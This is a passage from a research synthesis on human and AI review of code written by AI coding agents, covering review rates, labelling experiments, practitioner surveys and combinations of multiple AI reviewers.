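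The extra comments include the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request and later told the reviewer that it couldn't create one. This exchange took up the reviewer's time but had little to do with finding flaws.

The reviewers also asked fewer questions about how the agents' code worked or why it was there. Such questions opened 31% of people's conversations about human-written code but 17% of those about agent-generated code. Perhaps they expected less useful answers from an agent than from a colleague.

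The comparison uses 6,519 conversations about agents' code and 116,874 about human-written code. Each began with a comment on particular lines, so the data exclude changes that people approved without one. The study can show how people discuss agents' code, but not how often they approve it without a line comment.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than human-authored ones, although people merged the agents' work faster. But Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agent-authored changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-authored ones. Both results can be true, because a few very long conversations can raise the average even if most changes get no comments.

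### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's internal records to study what happens to review when nearly everyone starts using AI. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that developers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

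| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so people reviewed more pull requests in total than before. If the starting percentages held in early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests at that time and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

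The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This would happen if people had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved everything else quickly. It would also happen if a growing share of changes were easy, or if AI reviewers had already raised the points that people would have made.

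Review became thinner across the whole company, and reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-authored code. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they drew around 9% more human comments. Many of the comparisons above would miss a company-wide change like this because they only compare AI-authored with human-authored changes.

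### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Despite the thinner review, the company's usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if thin review had let through many that broke the product immediately.

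A steady merge rate by itself shows very little about how carefully code was reviewed. Reviewers may approve most code because they read it carefully and found it good, or because they didn't read it at all.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more useful. But it doesn't link each revert to the change it undoes, so it can't show whether unreviewed changes caused more trouble than reviewed ones. It can also stay flat while the number of failures grows. If the rate stays at 2%, a company that goes from 1,000 pull requests to 3,100 goes from 20 reverts to 62.

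Developers can also repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. He and colleagues found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging AI-authored code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were apparently just busier. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they couldn't see which files each fix touched.

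Vulnerabilities are the hardest kind of flaw to find this way. Those that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted about four years on average. If the company's vulnerabilities lasted as long, developers would have found fewer than one in five of those introduced in June 2025 by the time the study of the company ended. The company produced most of its AI-authored code after June 2025, so developers would have found an even smaller share of the vulnerabilities in that code.

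### Why approvals and comments don't measure attention

Suppose a colleague approves the photo upload without writing anything. Duma and colleagues would record no review if nobody else commented. Bodkin and colleagues would record a formal review by someone other than the author, while He and colleagues would record a silent approval. Yu and colleagues would record a higher approval rate and fewer comments per review for that reviewer. Zhong and colleagues wouldn't count the approval.

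None of these records shows how closely the colleague read the code. Someone who reads a good change carefully can rightly approve it without comment, so silent approval doesn't imply a careless review. Comments are somewhat better evidence of close reading, since a person usually has to look at a line to say something specific about it, but they may concern only style. Reviewers' stated trust in AI-generated code doesn't show how closely they read it either, because people may check code closely even when they trust it.

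Still, comments and approvals can be informative when they change together with workload. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, the changes got larger on average, and nearly all of the extra reviews had no comments. It is unlikely that reviewers read with the same care and simply had less to say. But we can't tell from these records how many flaws they missed as a result.

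### Changes with two human approvals

We can learn very little from these studies about what happens when two or more people approve an agent's change. Bodkin and colleagues counted pull requests with at least one formal review by somebody else, and He and colleagues counted those with any human review, so neither result separates changes with one approval from changes with two.

The closest figures come from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that more than one person took part in 20.8% of agent-authored changes and 29.3% of human-authored ones. But people can take part without approving, and one of them may be the person who invoked the agent. An agent's change that two people looked at may therefore have had only one independent check.

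GitHub records the account and time of each approval, so researchers could find changes approved by two people other than the person who invoked the AI. They could then check whether the later approver commented less often, or approved sooner after opening the review, than the same person did when nobody else had approved. Teams may ask for a second approval mainly on risky changes, so researchers would have to compare changes of similar risk.

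Researchers would also need to exclude approvals that no person gave. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began automatically approving some pull requests after an AI review. Other approvals may come from agents using developers' accounts, as could happen at Manji's company.

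## Experiments and surveys on reviewing AI-generated code

In an experiment, researchers can show every reviewer the same code and vary only the named author, to test whether reviewers treat an agent's change differently from a person's. GitHub's records don't allow this comparison because people and agents submit different changes. Researchers can also give some reviewers an AI system's comments and others none.

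### The same code under a different label

On GitHub, a reviewer can propose a revision, a small rewrite of some lines that others can accept with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject one such revision. Only some of the revisions were correct. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI system.

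The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

A team therefore shouldn't count on an "AI-generated" label to make its reviewers stricter, though the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 190 people per label and acceptance rates near 50%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. If only half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, the difference in wrong acceptances would have to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection.

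The result for complexity may matter more for agents' code than the result for labels. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions. If AI suggestions do make code more complex, accepting them could make later mistakes harder to spot.

According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), two smaller experiments did find that labels matter. In 2020, Huang and colleagues tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled ones slightly less often. The machine was supposedly an automated repair tool, which came before today's coding agents.

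Tang and colleagues studied 28 students who checked and repaired code from a language model, with or without being told where it came from. Knowing the source increased some kinds of checking and improved some results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this knowledge also increased the students' mental workload, and that they worked on short fragments in a laboratory.

Tang's result needn't conflict with Singh's, because Tang's group measured how people checked the code, while Singh's group measured the final decision. Someone can check harder and still make the same decision. A person who has to repair code also has more reason to investigate than one who only has to accept or reject a suggestion.

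### What practitioners say about their own reviews

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each person matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
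|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through every critical case | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains: ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| If doubt remains: block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
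| Would pause the review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When in doubt, respondents seldom chose to ask another reviewer. About one in six would typically do so for AI-authored code, compared with 11.0% for other code, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most preferred to settle the matter themselves or stop the change.

Respondents reported using about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-authored code as in human-written code (2.9 and 3.0 on average), but the mix was different. For AI-authored code, more of them ran or inspected tests, and the share who would rewrite part of the logic to check it rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. While 52.6% sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning, only 15.0% would trust an AI system's output because the tests passed. It is reasonable to examine tests more but rely on them less if the agent may have written them too.

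Of the 158 people who explained why AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. Another 29.1% described code that looked right but wasn't. Such code is a problem for any reviewer who relies on appearance to decide where to read closely.

### Why stated caution may not match conduct

The 43.9% who said they would block an AI-authored change were asked what they would do if they already had doubts about it. A reviewer who skims the photo upload and notices nothing strange won't have any doubts. Suppose she has doubts about 25% of human-authored changes and blocks 19% of those, but has doubts about only 10% of AI-authored changes, because they look tidier, and blocks 44% of those. She then blocks between 4% and 5% of each kind, even though she is more than twice as likely to block a change she doubts if AI wrote it.

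People also describe their reviews when they aren't under the pressure of a long queue, and at the company He and colleagues studied, reviews became thinner as each person's load grew. The wording of a question matters too, since few of Braz and Bacchelli's practitioners mentioned security until the researchers raised it.

The survey may have exaggerated the contrast as well. People who answer the same question about human and AI code can easily guess that the researchers expect a difference. Rahman and colleagues reduced this problem by letting respondents report no difference, and about half said the same evidence was enough to approve either kind of code. But the researchers recruited through public email addresses for almost 3,900 developers and advertised on LinkedIn, so the 239 who chose to take part may have had unusually strong opinions about AI-authored code.

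In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which the same paper cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. They were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the result is still a reason not to treat people's own assessments as measurements.

Still, the survey and Singh's experiment could both be right. Participants in the experiment judged one small revision, while survey respondents answered questions about whole pull requests, where a reviewer may worry about who will maintain the code. Reviewers might treat the two kinds of author alike for a few lines but differently for a 900-line change.

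### Who bears the cost of checking

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman et al., 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey. Respondents were willing to review an AI-authored change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation and evidence beyond automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when these things are missing. Suppose a developer spends five minutes prompting an agent and submits a change that takes an hour to review properly. Requiring a second approval adds another hour of reviewing but no work for the developer. Agents therefore make the volunteer's dilemma harder to solve, because they reduce the work of submitting a change but not of checking it.

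Some projects have responded with formal rules. Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required human involvement. Disclosure may help a project decide what to accept for review, but Singh's experiment gives little reason to expect that it will improve reviewers' decisions. Requiring submitters to explain and test their changes would at least move some of the work back to them.

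There is some evidence that projects have become harder to enter. Afroz and colleagues, also cited there, estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate fell about 18% below what it would otherwise have been. Stricter reviewers, worse submissions or both could explain the drop.

### Where an AI review directs attention

An AI can serve as an additional reviewer, but its comments may change how people look at the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, nearly all professionals. They did 72 reviews of small programs containing planted flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

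Developers began a third of the reviews with no AI comments and a third with a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They began the rest with a list of every planted flaw, which the researchers had compiled themselves but presented as an automatically generated review.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | List of every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
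| Planted flaws reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's review led people to report additional issues, mostly minor, but no more of the planted flaws. It also did not save reviewers time or make them more confident.

This is a poor result for an extra reviewer. GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted flaws on average, and people working alone had found half. If the two found flaws independently, together they should find 71%. The developers who started from GPT-4's review found only 50%, so they added about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the flaws GPT-4 had missed.

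Tufano and colleagues suggest that the AI review steered people towards the places it mentioned, and the line counts support this. Individual reviews covered about as much code with or without AI comments, but the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments together covered 23% fewer distinct lines because the reviewers more often looked at the same places. An AI review can therefore cause people who would otherwise have read different parts of the code to overlook the same parts.

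But some of the flaws that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. The experiment was small, and the researchers estimated that GPT-4's review could have anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a flaw. The evidence that the review changed where people looked is stronger than the evidence that it didn't help.

Current models would probably find more of the planted flaws than GPT-4 did. The condition with a complete list suggests that people would accept a better review and so report more flaws. The remaining risk would be flaws that the AI reviewer misses, because people may hardly look for them.

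### Reliance in everyday use

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. Many developers seem to use AI before that point. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most also said they checked whether AI comments were valid, but that doesn't direct them to lines the AI didn't comment on.

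Developers may also prefer the riskier order, in which they see the AI's review first. The company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI tool, one that presented a review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025).

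People don't necessarily stop commenting when a company introduces an AI reviewer. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after one company did so, a change that was not statistically significant. But a count of comments wouldn't show a change in where people comment, and Tufano's reviewers commented in different places without commenting less.

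*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites Tufano's experiment when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. Singh's newer experiment also concerns reliance, but it tested a single suggested revision rather than a full AI review. We therefore have little direct evidence of how today's much stronger AI reviewers affect what people notice.

Developers can also rely on an AI reviewer too little. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

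### Several AI reviewers on one change

A team that runs several AI reviewers can pass on everything they report, or only what at least two of them report. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of reporting a given flaw and a 10% chance of raising a given false alarm, independently of the others.

| | Chance of reporting the flaw | Chance of raising the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
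| Three reviewers, any one is enough | 66% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, at least two must agree | 22% | 3% |

Three reviewers can catch more flaws than one while raising more false alarms, or do less of both, depending on how many must object to hold up a merge. Among human reviewers, one objection is usually enough. That works if objections are few and mostly worth discussing, but it takes a lot of time with reviewers that object constantly.

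*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that merges comments from several AI reviewers and discards those that only one reviewer made. Another AI stage, the validator, can then check the remaining comments. The researchers tested the system on past faults that had cost a short-video company money.

With the largest model, adding the validator reduced the share of key bugs the system caught from 31% to 20% and the rate of false alarms from 88% to 75%. With a different model, the validator reduced false alarms slightly without losing any key bugs. The percentages suggest that there were only 45 key bugs, so the drop in key bugs caught amounts to five bugs. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and the exact rates are out of date.

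Newer systems still raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently judged correct code as failing to meet its requirements. If people have to investigate each false alarm, adding AI reviewers can use up the human attention it was supposed to save.

### When models review their own code

Two copies of one model have the same training, so we expect them to miss many of the same flaws. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-generated work. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently written the pieces, reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did models from OpenAI and Google.

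Song measured overlap as the share of two reviewers' combined findings that both had made. Two sessions with the same model overlapped by 52%, while different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. If two reviewers each found a third of the errors independently, the overlap would be only 20%. Different models therefore seem to find many of the same errors, though this could be partly because some errors are easy for everyone to find. At Lucent, by contrast, human reviewers on the same team seldom found the same defects.

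Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from adding a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

Song's data have problems too. The records for the model reviewing its own work lacked the raw output, and Song excluded one set of them because its source was uncertain. But other evidence points the same way. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among larger and more accurate models, so better AI reviewers may not be more independent.

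In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI review of AI-written code on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 wrote a solution, and then one of the two models reviewed it without running it. The reviewer could return the solution unchanged or rewrite it. The study measured the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
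|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex failed 33 problems without review. It repaired 21 of them when reviewing its own work, and Claude repaired 26 when reviewing Codex's work. A model can therefore correct many of its own mistakes, although some of these repairs may have succeeded only because Codex had a second attempt. Claude may have repaired more because it has different blind spots or because it is better at these problems in general.

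When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had worked. This illustrates Sagan's warning that an extra safeguard can introduce new failures. A reviewer who only comments or approves can't break working code this way, so teams may want to limit what an AI reviewer can change.

### Accountability between reviewers

Code review may also make people more careful because they expect colleagues to judge their work. Alami and colleagues studied this through 16 interviews and focus groups that carried out simulated reviews. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the findings, review by colleagues can turn individual responsibility for the code into collective accountability, but an AI reviewer disrupts the reciprocal part of that accountability.

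An author and a human reviewer can hold each other to account. The reviewer may check the photo upload more carefully because he expects the author to ask why he approved it if it causes a breach. An AI reviewer can generate an explanation, but it has no reputation on the team to protect.

Collective accountability and diffusion of responsibility can both arise when people share a task. People may work harder if their colleagues can see what they contributed, as at Lucent, or do less if an approval doesn't show how much they did. The interviews can show that developers feel accountable to one another, but not whether this feeling helps them find more flaws.

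Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) also seemed to find AI feedback emotionally easier to take than feedback from colleagues, and they reported that clear, neutral comments took less effort to process. This could help developers who find criticism stressful. But if human review is uncomfortable partly because developers don't want to let colleagues down, removing that discomfort might also remove a reason to be careful.

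### Two people who read the same AI review

These experiments varied labels, complexity and AI assistance, but not the number of people who had to approve a change. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight related studies and don't describe any of them as varying the number of approvers either. The value of a second human approver for AI-generated code therefore has to be inferred from other results.

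Tufano's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 42% of flaws, and a person who starts from its comments accepts those findings and notices one in seven of the rest. Two such people would together find about 57% if they miss flaws independently. If one person instead finds half of the flaws before seeing the AI review, that person and the AI would together find 71%.

This comparison assumes that the person and the AI reviewer miss flaws independently, which is probably too optimistic. It also relies on one small experiment with an old model. But it suggests that a team could gain more by having one reviewer read the code before the AI's comments than by adding a second approver who reads the comments first.
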